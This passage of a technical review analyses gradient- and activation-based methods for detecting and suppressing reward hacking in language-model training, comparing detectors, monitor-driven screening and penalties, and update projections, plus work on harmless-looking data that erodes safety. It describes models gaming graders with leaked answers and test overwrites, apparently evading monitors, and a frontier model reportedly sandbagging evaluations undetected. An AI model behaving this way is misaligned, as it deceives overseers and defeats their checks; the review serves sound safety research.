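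GRIFT's developers also tested whether simpler representations would do as well. They clustered text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise what a text says, and the model's activations in the same five layers that GRIFT uses. They also trained a linear classifier on those activations with labelled examples. These are the results on the maths problems:

| Method | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
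|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Activations, clustered | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Text embeddings, clustered | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Activations, linear classifier | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The comparison between GRIFT and clustered activations is the most informative, since both use the same layers and the same kind of clustering. GRIFT scores 0.12 higher at step 5, 0.10 higher at step 10 and 0.06 higher at step 15. Gradients therefore seem to provide some information that activations don't, though less than the comparison with TRACE and the text monitor suggests.

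The classifier's scores are strange for two reasons. First, it should have done at least as well as clustering, unless it overfitted, which is easy with thousands of activations per example. K-means with two centres divides the space with a flat boundary, and a linear classifier can draw any flat boundary and has labels to learn from. Second, its score hardly moves while the share of hacks rises from 29% at step 5 to 92% at step 20. An F1 for one class would normally change a lot. Guessing by coin toss, for example, would score 0.59 on the honest class at step 5 and 0.14 at step 20. That row may contain some other measure, such as AUC or accuracy on a balanced sample. Either way, 0.49 is poor evidence for the developers' conclusion that a linear classifier cannot detect reward hacking from activations.

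### What an F1 of 0.8 is worth

GRIFT's developers do not specify which class counts as positive in their F1 scores, and this matters a great deal here. A detector that gives every response the same label has a recall of 1 for that label, and its precision is the label's share $s$ of the batch. Its F1 is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}.$$

The developers published group sizes for steps 5 and 10 and hacking ratios for later steps, which are enough to compute the F1 score from calling every response honest. At step 5 on BigMath, for instance, there were 109 hacks and 261 honest responses, so the F1 on the honest class is $2\times261/(370+261)=0.83$.

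| Test and step | Share of hacks | Always "hack": F1 on hacks | Always "honest": F1 on honest responses | GRIFT, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, 5 | 29% | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BigMath, 10 | 18% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| BigMath, 20 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| AR-LSAT, 5 | 88% | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| AR-LSAT, 10 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| APPS code, 300 | 81% | 0.90 | 0.32 | about 0.80 |

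If hacks are the positive class, GRIFT beats a constant answer on the early maths problems but does worse than one on AR-LSAT and code. The results reverse if honest responses are the positive class, with GRIFT clearly ahead on AR-LSAT and code.

(The group sizes themselves are a little puzzling. The developers describe hacking as increasing gradually, but on AR-LSAT the share is 88% at step 5 and 78% at step 30, and on BigMath it drops between steps 5 and 10. The groups may contain a different selection of responses from the one behind the ratios.)

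The code results suggest that the F1 scores treat hacks as the positive class. By the hint-swapping test, 55 to 59% of the responses in GRIFT's non-hacking cluster on code were honest, depending on the step. With a precision of 0.59, even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.74 on the honest class, below the reported 0.80. The text monitor's F1 of about 0.10 also fits this reading if the monitor missed most hacks. If hacks are the positive class, flagging every response on the code test would have given a higher F1 than GRIFT, TRACE or the monitor.

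The maths score at step 20 suggests the opposite. Hacks made up 92% of the examples, so if they were the positive class, an F1 of 0.16 would mean that GRIFT caught fewer than one hack in ten. Even an arbitrary split into equal halves would have scored 0.65. If honest examples were the positive class, the same split would score 0.14, close to GRIFT's score.

The reported score could also be an average of the two F1 scores weighted by class size, a standard option in software. Giving the same answer every time would then score 0.58 and 0.75 on the two early maths checkpoints, 0.82 and 0.73 on AR-LSAT, and 0.73 on code. GRIFT would score higher in all five cases, though only by about 0.01 in two. This reading fits most of the numbers but not the 0.16, since a constant answer would have scored 0.88 at that step.

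GRIFT's lead in F1 doesn't establish that it separates hacks from honest responses better than the other detectors do. When most responses are hacks, a detector that flags many responses gets a high F1 on hacks, while one that flags few gets a low F1 even if every response it flags is a hack. AUC would avoid this problem, and it could be calculated from the scores produced by GRIFT, TRACE and any monitor that can give a numerical rating.

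The make-up of GRIFT's clusters is better evidence because it does not depend on the convention. On the maths problems, the hint-swapping test labelled 80% of responses honest in one cluster and 36% in the other at step 5, 82% and 34% at step 10, 75% and 23% at step 15, and 47% and 4.5% at step 20. On code, the gap was at least 45 percentage points at all five checkpoints. The results varied little across four random seeds. Gradient fingerprints clearly track something closely related to the labels, though difficulty is the main competing explanation.

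### Would a stronger reader have caught the same hacks?

GRIFT's developers chose Qwen monitors because the models under test were small Qwen models, and they describe the monitor as a representative baseline, not an upper bound for text-based methods. But GRIFT used a stronger model, GPT-5.3, to label its clusters from 16 responses each. GPT-5.3 had the same prompt template as the Qwen monitors, so its labels give a rough idea of how a frontier model would have performed as the monitor.

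On code at step 300, GPT-5.3 passed as honest all the sampled responses from the non-hacking cluster and 3% of those from the hacking cluster. If those rates held for every response in each cluster, and anything it did not pass counted as flagged, its F1 on hacks would be about 0.88, close to the clusters' own score. The true figure could be lower, because the sampled responses are the most typical of their clusters and borderline ones may be harder to judge. Still, the estimate is far above the 32B Qwen model's 0.10, so a capable enough monitor can evidently detect many of the code hacks from their text.

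GPT-5.3 also missed many hacks on code. It passed every response in the cluster that GRIFT had labeled non-hacking, but 44% of those responses were hacks. The two therefore seem to have missed much the same hacks on this test.

The results on maths problems at step 20 better support the developers' claim. GPT-5.3 passed 31% of the sampled responses from the hacking cluster, but only 4.5% of responses there were honest by the hint-swapping test. Most of the responses it passed must therefore have been hacks with convincing reasoning, which GRIFT had placed correctly. In a typical run, that is about four hacks out of 16 sampled responses. However, GRIFT's F1 at this checkpoint was 0.16, which is hard to reconcile with such clean clusters. Running GPT-5.3 on all the maths and code responses would settle the matter.

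Other studies find that language models are good at spotting hacks that leave traces in the text. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by writing the expected test outputs into the program or editing the test files. It compared three detection methods with human review and with one another. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests that the agent never saw improved on it only minimally. These results may not carry over to implicit hacking, because copying a number from the prompt into a plausible derivation doesn't leave a record the way editing a test file does.

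How the responses are presented to the judge may also matter. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 517 human-verified coding trajectories covering 54 categories of exploit. (The benchmark is also called TRACE but is unrelated to the truncation method.) Earlier work had judges classify each trajectory in isolation. Deshpande and colleagues compare this with a contrastive setup, which they consider more realistic, where the judge looks for anomalies among several trajectories. GRIFT builds in a similar contrast by sorting the batch into two groups before the judge reads anything, but the judge then sees one response at a time and cannot compare them.

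### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It needs only a forward pass, the ordinary calculation that produces the output, so it can run while the model is still writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built one for reward hacking in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, and their results suggest that GRIFT's linear classifier, which scored 0.49, is a weak baseline.

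They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. Each model got one LoRA adapter trained on ordinary instructions and another trained on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that exploit how they are graded. They recorded activations from the last four layers and passed them through sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active features out of thousands. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on these features to tell the two adapters' activations apart. A response's score is the classifiers' output averaged over tokens and layers, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a hack.

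Wilhelm and colleagues tested the probe on unseen adapters trained on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples, and F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. On the adapters trained only on hacks, F1 was 0.90 for Falcon, 0.96 for Llama and 0.78 for Qwen.

The reference labels for these numbers come from GPT-4o, which read the answers and decided whether they gamed the grading. An F1 of 0.9 therefore means that the probe mostly agrees with an output monitor, so the experiment cannot show that the probe catches hacks such a monitor misses. The F1 was also 1.000 for all three control adapters, which had never trained on hacks. If GPT-4o found no hacks there, an F1 on hacks would be undefined, so the positive class was probably different for those rows. The classifier also learned to distinguish two adapters, so it may partly recognise each adapter's general writing style.

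Activations may still be useful before the answer is complete. In the Llama model, the probe's score was high early in the chain of thought and then declined, whereas in the Qwen model it rose towards the end. A monitor that used only the beginning would do better on Llama than on Qwen. GRIFT currently computes its gradient from a finished response, so it cannot stop a hack midway.

Neither experiment settles whether gradients contain more information about hacking than activations do. Wilhelm and colleagues had labelled adapters, a much larger amount of supervision than GRIFT's 32 judged responses, and their hacks are more overt than a copied problem ID. A fair test would train probes and gradient classifiers on the same labelled responses and test them on the same later checkpoints. (Activations can also help trace misbehaviour back to fine-tuning examples, which is a different task from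 monitoring responses.)

### How readable frontier reasoning still is

Detectors that don't depend on the text become more useful if models stop writing down what they are doing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quotes the model's documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

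OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. In its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. The company still monitors chains of thought but stresses the need for auditing techniques that go beyond them. None of this measures reward hacking during training, where a model may leave a shortcut out of its chain of thought without being told to.

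Changes in architecture could make the text even less informative. Looped Transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by OpenAI's use of this design in Astra. They were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque.

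Gradients and activations remain available in such a model, because the loss on the written tokens still depends on the network's intermediate computation. But GRIFT would also be weakened, because GPT-5.3 can label the clusters only if the chains of thought contain enough clues to tell which group is worse on average. If both groups read equally well, the clustering might still separate them, but nobody would know which was which. The experiments also used models with 3 or 4 billion weights, far smaller than the frontier models whose reasoning worries these experts.

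### What each detector needs

| Detector | Access and other requirements | When it gives a result |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitor | The prompt and the written reasoning | During or after the response |
| TRACE | A way to make the model answer from a cut-off chain of thought, the automatic check, and the model from before training for the threshold | After the response |
| Activation probe | The model's activations, and usually labelled examples | During the response |
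| GRIFT | The weights, a forward and a backward pass, a batch of responses, and a strong model to judge 32 of them | After a whole batch |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a model could run a text monitor if the company reveals the chain of thought. TRACE also requires control over where the reasoning stops, and its repeated sampling makes it slower. Activation probes and GRIFT are mostly for the developer or anyone working with an open-weight model.

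For people in that position, the main extra computation for gradients over activations is the backward pass, which carries the error signal from the loss back through the layers. It takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass when it covers all the weights, and less when it covers only a few adapters. During reinforcement learning the developer runs backward passes on the model's responses anyway, so collecting fingerprints from the training step itself might take little extra computation. GRIFT instead computed them separately, on saved checkpoints.

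## Can gradient signals stop hacking during training?

In the simplest form of RLVR, a training step adds up the gradients of the sampled responses, each with its own multiplier:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_i a_i\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta),$$

where $a_i$ is positive if response $z_i$ earned an above-average reward and negative if it earned less. A developer who suspects that a response is a hack can discard it, which sets $a_i$ to zero. They can also give it a smaller or negative $a_i$, or leave the individual responses alone and change the sum before applying it. Researchers have tried all three, though some of the experiments concern harmful fine-tuning data or emergent misalignment, and those methods may not carry over to reward hacking.

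### Discarding flagged responses

Wang, Pham and colleagues used GRIFT as a filter in rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling responses from a model, rejecting the bad ones and fine-tuning on the rest. They ran RLVR with the loophole in place and stopped before hacking became dominant, at step 10 on BigMath and step 20 on code. From that checkpoint, they sampled responses to the whole training set and kept those with correct final answers. They then used GRIFT, TRACE or random selection to choose a subset for supervised fine-tuning.

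True accuracy is the share of test problems that the model answers correctly under the hint-swapping test, which excludes successes that depend on the planted hint. The AR-LSAT column gives ordinary accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. All figures are percentages.

| Training | BigMath, true accuracy | BigMath, accuracy with the hint | Code, true accuracy | Code, accuracy with the hint | AR-LSAT |
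|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data, no loophole | 48.4 | – | 36.5 | – | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7 | 67.9 | 16.2 | 81.9 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint where filtering began | 30.5 | 42.0 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 54.6 | 48.3 |
| TRACE selection | 35.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 67.2 | 50.4 |
| GRIFT selection | 37.1 | 45.7 | 23.3 | 32.8 | 53.5 |

GRIFT gives the best result on all three tasks, but much of the damage remains. On BigMath, the loophole lowered true accuracy by 42.7 points, and the model trained on GRIFT's selection scores 11.3 points below the clean one. Most of the improvement over the untreated run comes from stopping reinforcement learning at step 10, when true accuracy was still 30.5%. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection then added 6.6 points, compared with 1.5 for a random selection. On code, 13.2 of the 20.3 lost points were not recovered.

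The code results look better when measured by how much the model still relies on the hint. Subtracting true accuracy from accuracy with the hint gives roughly the share of problems that the model gets right only because of the hint. This share was 30% at the starting checkpoint. It fell to 10% with GRIFT but rose to 39% with random selection and 52% with TRACE. On BigMath, the share fell only from 12% to 9%.

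The test sets are small, and the paper gives one number per method. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is about 9 of 440 problems on BigMath and 7 of 230 on AR-LSAT, which could easily be chance. Its lead on code, about 21 of 271, is less likely to be.

The makeup of the selected data supports the same conclusion. On BigMath, 88% of the responses that GRIFT kept passed the hint-swapping test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Wang, Pham and colleagues don't give the share for random selection, but we can make a rough guess from the table. At the starting checkpoint, 73% of correct test answers were genuine (30.5 of every 42.0). If the training problems were similar, TRACE selected no higher a share of genuine responses than random selection would have, and its 3-point lead over random selection needs another explanation.

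The procedure also depends on stopping in time, since GRIFT's F1 on BigMath had collapsed by step 20. A developer who doesn't know about the loophole sees only a rising reward and has no obvious reason to stop at step 10.

### Screening and penalties driven by a monitor

Other researchers have run a monitor during reinforcement learning and compared two ways of handling the responses it flags. Screening removes them from the update, much as GRIFT's filter removes flagged responses from the fine-tuning data. A penalty instead lowers their reward. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer, a flagged hack gets no more reward than a wrong answer. The update then makes the hack less likely when another attempt at the same problem gets a higher reward.

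The comparison used Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. The loophole let the model overwrite the function that tests its code. The prompt named that function but didn't mention the loophole. The model hacked in 0.09% of responses before training. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end of training it hacked in about 79% of responses. The researchers ran each intervention three times.

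With a perfect monitor, penalizing hacks kept the hacking rate near 0%, and screening them out of the updates kept it at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Hacking rose slightly under screening even though the monitor removed every hack from the updates. Some responses overwrote the test function but also contained a correct solution, so they did not count as hacks, and training on them reinforced overwriting.

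Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results:

- When the researchers flipped labels to lower the perfect monitor's accuracy to 90%, one of the three penalty runs learned to hack, and average hacking was 15%.
- A linear probe on the model's activations was only about 80% accurate during the penalty runs, yet none of them learned to hack. With screening, one run did.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judged the text with about 50% accuracy during training but caught roughly 85 to 95% of the hacks. As a penalty it still gave some protection. With screening, two of three runs learned to hack. Coding performance suffered in both cases because the judge flagged so many honest responses.

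Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening can fail abruptly because it shrinks the batch. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half of the responses, so the hacks it missed made up most of the remaining ones.

These results suggest that GRIFT might work better as a penalty than as a filter, but Wang, Pham and colleagues tested it only as a filter, after reinforcement learning had ended. The comparison is also loose because the LeetCode hacks are visible in the code.

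### Reweighting examples

Screening and penalties require classifying each response, whereas *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives each one a continuous weight. The paper considers a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload, some of which may be harmful. The company applies one part of the defence before a customer's data arrives and the other during fine-tuning.

The preparation makes harmful examples produce small gradients. Let $L_{\text{harm}}$ be the loss on a set of known harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far this loss could fall if the weights moved by at most a small distance $\rho$, and they train the model to keep that number low while it still refuses harmful requests. By the first-order formula,

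$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\delta)\;\approx\;\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert,$$

so a low value means a short gradient, and the first steps on similar harmful data will barely change the model.

During fine-tuning, each example gets a score that compares the probability of its answer $y_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$ to the same prompt. The scores then determine the weights within the batch:

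$$r_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$, an example that scores 2 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores −2. The weight multiplies the example's gradient, but it is computed from the model's output probabilities, not from gradient similarity.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 80% were grade-school maths problems and 20% were harmful. They then counted how often the model gave harmful answers to 699 malicious prompts.

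| Defence | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Preparation for small harmful gradients | 13.0% | 16.0% |
| The same, plus weights | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| The same, plus practice at refusing after a simulated harmful step | 1.2% | 15.1% |

The weights therefore remove about two thirds of the harmful answers that remain after the preparation, but lower the maths score by 2 points. The defence was weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, where 24% of answers were still harmful, compared with 11% for Lisa, an earlier defence.

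This weighting rule would probably not help against reward hacking. It works because a safety-trained model is already more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than to answer it. A maths problem with a leaked answer would not trigger a refusal, so the model would assign both honest and hacked solutions a much higher probability than a refusal.

An automatic check gives every correct response to a problem the same reward, so training can't favour the better-reasoned ones. A gradient-based reward could in principle distinguish these from the other correct responses. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) proposes Gradient-Aligned Reward, which adds a bonus for correct responses whose gradient has a high cosine similarity to that of an expert's worked solution. The paper hypothesises that correct answers reached by qualitatively different routes have only weakly aligned gradients.

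The bonus changes $a_i$. Suppose, for example, that four attempts at a problem all pass the check. Two are honest, with a similarity of 0.8 to the expert solution, and two are hacks, with a similarity of 0.1. Without a bonus, every reward equals the average, so training doesn't change the model. With a bonus of half the similarity, the rewards are 1.4, 1.4, 1.05 and 1.05, and the average is 1.225. Training now makes the honest attempts more likely and the hacks less likely. But the incentive to use leaked answers is strongest on problems that are too hard for the model. If the two honest attempts fail and earn nothing, the average drops to 0.525, below the hacks' reward of 1.05, so training reinforces the hacks despite the bonus.

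The method also needs an expert solution for every problem it is used on, and some hacks would imitate that solution. In the APPS tests with a planted solution, a model that copies that solution could produce much the same text as the expert, and that text might have a similar gradient.

### Changing the update itself

Gradient regularization requires no verdict or score for individual responses. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks are often sharp peaks in the reward. An odd arrangement of brackets may fool a judge, for instance, while a slightly different one does not. An honest solution keeps its reward when its wording changes a little. They therefore maximise

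$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient here is that of the whole objective, so the method doesn't identify bad examples. In practice, it computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference to steer towards flatter regions. This adds about 0.09 seconds to a step that already spends 7.4 seconds generating responses.

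In one experiment, Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school maths problems while a small language model, given the correct answers, graded their responses. Without regularization, the models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the accuracy of the model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model. With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached 55.5%, compared with 67.8% with gradient regularization. When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the same model reached 75.7% with gradient regularization, so the weak judge still lowered accuracy by about 8 points.

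The method also helped when the reward came from a model of human preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, a model with 3 billion weights trained this way beat reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% without regularization.

The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption clearly fits text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method might favour a hack that sits in a flat region, though they didn't encounter one. Copying a leaked answer may be such a hack, because small changes to the wording of the surrounding reasoning don't reduce the reward.

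Results from Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, fit this explanation. On BigMath with the same loophole as before, gradient regularization delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it. Their own method, trusted-direction projection, restricts the direction of the updates instead of penalising their size. They had noticed that the main direction of weight change shifts more in a run that hacks than in a clean one.

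The method begins with a few supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, a singular value decomposition splits the resulting change into separate directions, ordered by size. Let $u_1,\ldots,u_K$ be the top $K$ directions on the output side of the matrix, and let $\alpha_i$ be each one's share of their total size. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces the gradient $G$ with

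$$G^{\parallel}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,u_i u_i^{\top}G.$$

The projection removes every part of the gradient that lies outside the trusted directions. In the toy model with a task path and a hint path, the gradient of the example that relied on the hint was (−0.011, −0.218). If clean training had moved only the first weight, the projection would leave (−0.011, 0), and the training step would teach the model almost nothing about the hint.

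Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 problems and measured the true reward without the loophole.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization, which also seeks flat regions | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
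| Trusted directions, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

These are the strongest results so far against a planted loophole, but they may stop just before the protection wears off. The reported settings imply 2,048 responses per step. At eight responses per problem, two epochs take about 190 steps, and Deng and colleagues describe the runs with $K=5$ and $K=10$ as free of hacking until step 200. The model avoided saturating the hackable reward for 400 steps only with $K=1$, while ordinary training saturated it in about 50.

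The paper, self-described as preliminary, also doesn't show that using clean directions in particular made the difference. Limiting updates to one to ten directions per matrix restricts all learning, and much of the true reward may already have been present before the restricted updates began. A run with the same number of random directions would help separate these explanations.

GRASP applies the same decomposition for the opposite purpose. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, first fine-tune on the suspect data with no protection. They take the single largest direction of change in each adapted matrix, described by an output vector $u$ and an input vector $v$, and discard the fine-tuned model. They then fine-tune again from the start and remove that direction from every gradient:

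$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

Here $\langle g,uv^\top\rangle$ is the dot product of the two matrices. The model can still use anything it had already learned along that direction, but training can't easily add to it. The method requires one extra fine-tuning run.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method needs no labels, but the largest gradient direction has to be the unwanted one. They assume that every example pushes the unwanted trait in the same direction, while the task gradients spread over many directions. If the shared push is five times as strong as the average task gradient, and the task gradients spread evenly over 16 directions, their theorem guarantees an alignment of at least 0.9 between the recovered direction and the true one, ignoring sampling noise. If the two are equally strong, the guarantee drops to 0.5.

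When a model with 32 billion weights was fine-tuned on insecure code without GRASP, 59.1% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, or 4.0% after excluding incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to 0% over 800 answers. The model still wrote vulnerable code, the task it was fine-tuned for, 92.3% of the time, compared with 93.9% without GRASP. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.5% to 0.6%.

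The third test used real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 0.397. The quality of the financial advice, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

None of these tests involved reward hacking, where GRASP's central assumption is harder to defend. GRASP removes the largest direction because in contaminated training it should carry the side effect, whereas trusted-direction projection keeps the largest directions because in clean training they carry much of what the model learns about the task. In a reinforcement learning run with both real learning and hacking, the largest direction could be either one or a mixture. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend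 inspecting it before removing it. Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from clean data, but someone has to supply that data and confirm that it is clean.

### Does the signal stay informative once training uses it?

Training on the responses that a detector passes can favour the hacks it misses. On BigMath, 12% of the responses GRIFT selected were still hacks. Their fingerprints were similar enough to those of honest responses to pass, and fine-tuning makes such hacks more likely. Wang, Pham and colleagues report the accuracy of the fine-tuned models but not how well GRIFT detects hacks in those models' responses.

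In the LeetCode experiments, the accuracy of the probe and language-model judge used as monitors fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of the runs in which the model learned to hack. In the other runs, it changed only slightly. The researchers found two possible forms of evasion. In one run, responses grew unusually long, and the judge was less accurate on long responses. In a run with the probe, the model seemed to add more superfluous comments and misleading explanations to its code. But there were too few runs to establish that evasion caused the drop, and the model may instead have shifted to kinds of responses that the monitors handled badly from the start.

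Blocking a direction in the weights can also stop working as training continues. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested a variant of GRASP that found the direction from labelled activations instead of weight changes. The share of misaligned answers rose from 1.0% after one epoch on insecure code to 9.8% after two. They think the model learned to encode the same trait in other directions. When they took the direction from the weight changes, misalignment was 0% after two and three epochs. They also checked whether the optimiser was restoring the blocked direction in the medical-advice model. That direction's share of the weight change was on average 49 times smaller than in the unprotected model, so the optimiser had restored little of it.

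In *Antibody*, harmful examples already tended to score lower than harmless ones before fine-tuning, and the gap widened during training. This setting is more favourable than reinforcement learning, however, because the customer's examples are fixed in advance and can't change in response to the score.

Gradient length may be the easiest signal to make unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues found that it rose when an unregularized model began to fool its judge, so it could be a useful warning sign. But gradient regularization deliberately keeps the gradient short, and they caution that a short gradient could then be misleading if the model has settled on a hack in a flat region.

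## Can gradients find harmless-looking data that weakens safety?

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* that fine-tuning on harmless-looking examples, such as a list of party ideas or a worked sum, can weaken a model's safety, and that some of these examples do far more damage than others. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no explicitly harmful answers to 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning. They took the training examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two common instruction datasets, and used a keyword search to remove openly harmful entries.

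### Close to harmful answers, far from refusals

The reference set contained ten requests for help with illegal activities. Each appeared once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one, usually a refusal. With $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the average gradients of the two kinds of answer, a training example $z$ gets the score

$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

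The method uses gradients from only the first ten tokens of each response, which usually indicate whether the model will refuse. It rescales these gradients so that short responses don't dominate.

Apart from the rescaling, the first-order formula implies that the score measures how much a small step on $z$ raises the odds of a harmful answer over a refusal. If one example raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.3 and of the refusal by 0.5, and another raises them by 0.2 and 0, then ranking only by similarity to harmful answers rates the first example as worse, even though training on it makes refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

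He et al. fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time, then used GPT-3.5 to judge how many of the 520 requests got an explicit harmful answer. Researchers call this share the attack success rate, even when the "attack" is only a direct request, as it is here.

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
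| 100 highest by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest by gradients | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The paper's headline rise from 13% to above 70% comes from the activation method, which picks examples whose final hidden state resembles that of a harmful example. Gradients did slightly worse than the activation method on Alpaca and much better on Dolly.

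That comparison favours gradients, because only the gradient method used refusals as well as harmful answers as reference examples. Without the refusals, the examples it ranked most similar to harmful answers weakened safety less than those it ranked least similar. On Dolly, training on the 100 most similar examples gave an attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 47.9% for the 100 least similar. On Alpaca, the rates were 46.6% and 53.1%. The gradient method's advantage on Dolly may therefore come from using both kinds of reference example rather than from using gradients.

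Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems. Rewriting the responses of 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." in front, raised attack success from 13.0% to 55.5%. The researchers suspect that such examples make the model less likely to open a response with "I'm sorry", and safety training seems to depend heavily on those first few tokens.

The selected examples also weakened safety in other models, though less, so their danger is only partly specific to the model used to select them. Compared with random examples, they raised attack success by 53.5 percentage points in the model that had supplied the gradients, 33.0 in Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family, 17.4 in Llama 3 8B and 14.6 in Google's Gemma 7B.

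### Making the method cheap enough for a million examples

Reddy and colleagues wanted to filter whole post-training datasets, which requires gradients that use far fewer computing resources. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, simplifies the one in *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026), which scaled training data attribution to models with 70 billion weights.

It starts with a single weight matrix. Let $X$ hold the activations that enter the matrix, with one row per token, and let $\delta Y$ hold the error signals that arrive at its output. The gradient is $\delta Y^{\top}X$. SimpleLoRIF never builds it. It first shrinks each row of both tables to 32 numbers with fixed random matrices and only then combines them:

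$$M=(\delta Y\,P_{\text{out}})^{\top}(X\,P_{\text{in}}).$$

$M$ has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries and, as in GRIFT, the random projection preserves dot products on average.

The next step replaces $M$ with the closest matrix of the form $uv^{\top}$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of 32 numbers. This is a rank-1 approximation, and it cuts storage from 1,024 numbers to 64. The similarity of two examples $z$ and $z'$ is then

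$$s(z,z')=\sum_{\ell}\,(u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)\,(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

summed over the weight matrices $\ell$. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. Roughly speaking, $v$ describes what came into the matrix and $u$ describes how its output should change. If the two dot products are 0.6 and 0.5, the matrix adds 0.30 to the score. If the inputs are alike but the desired changes are unrelated, it adds nothing.

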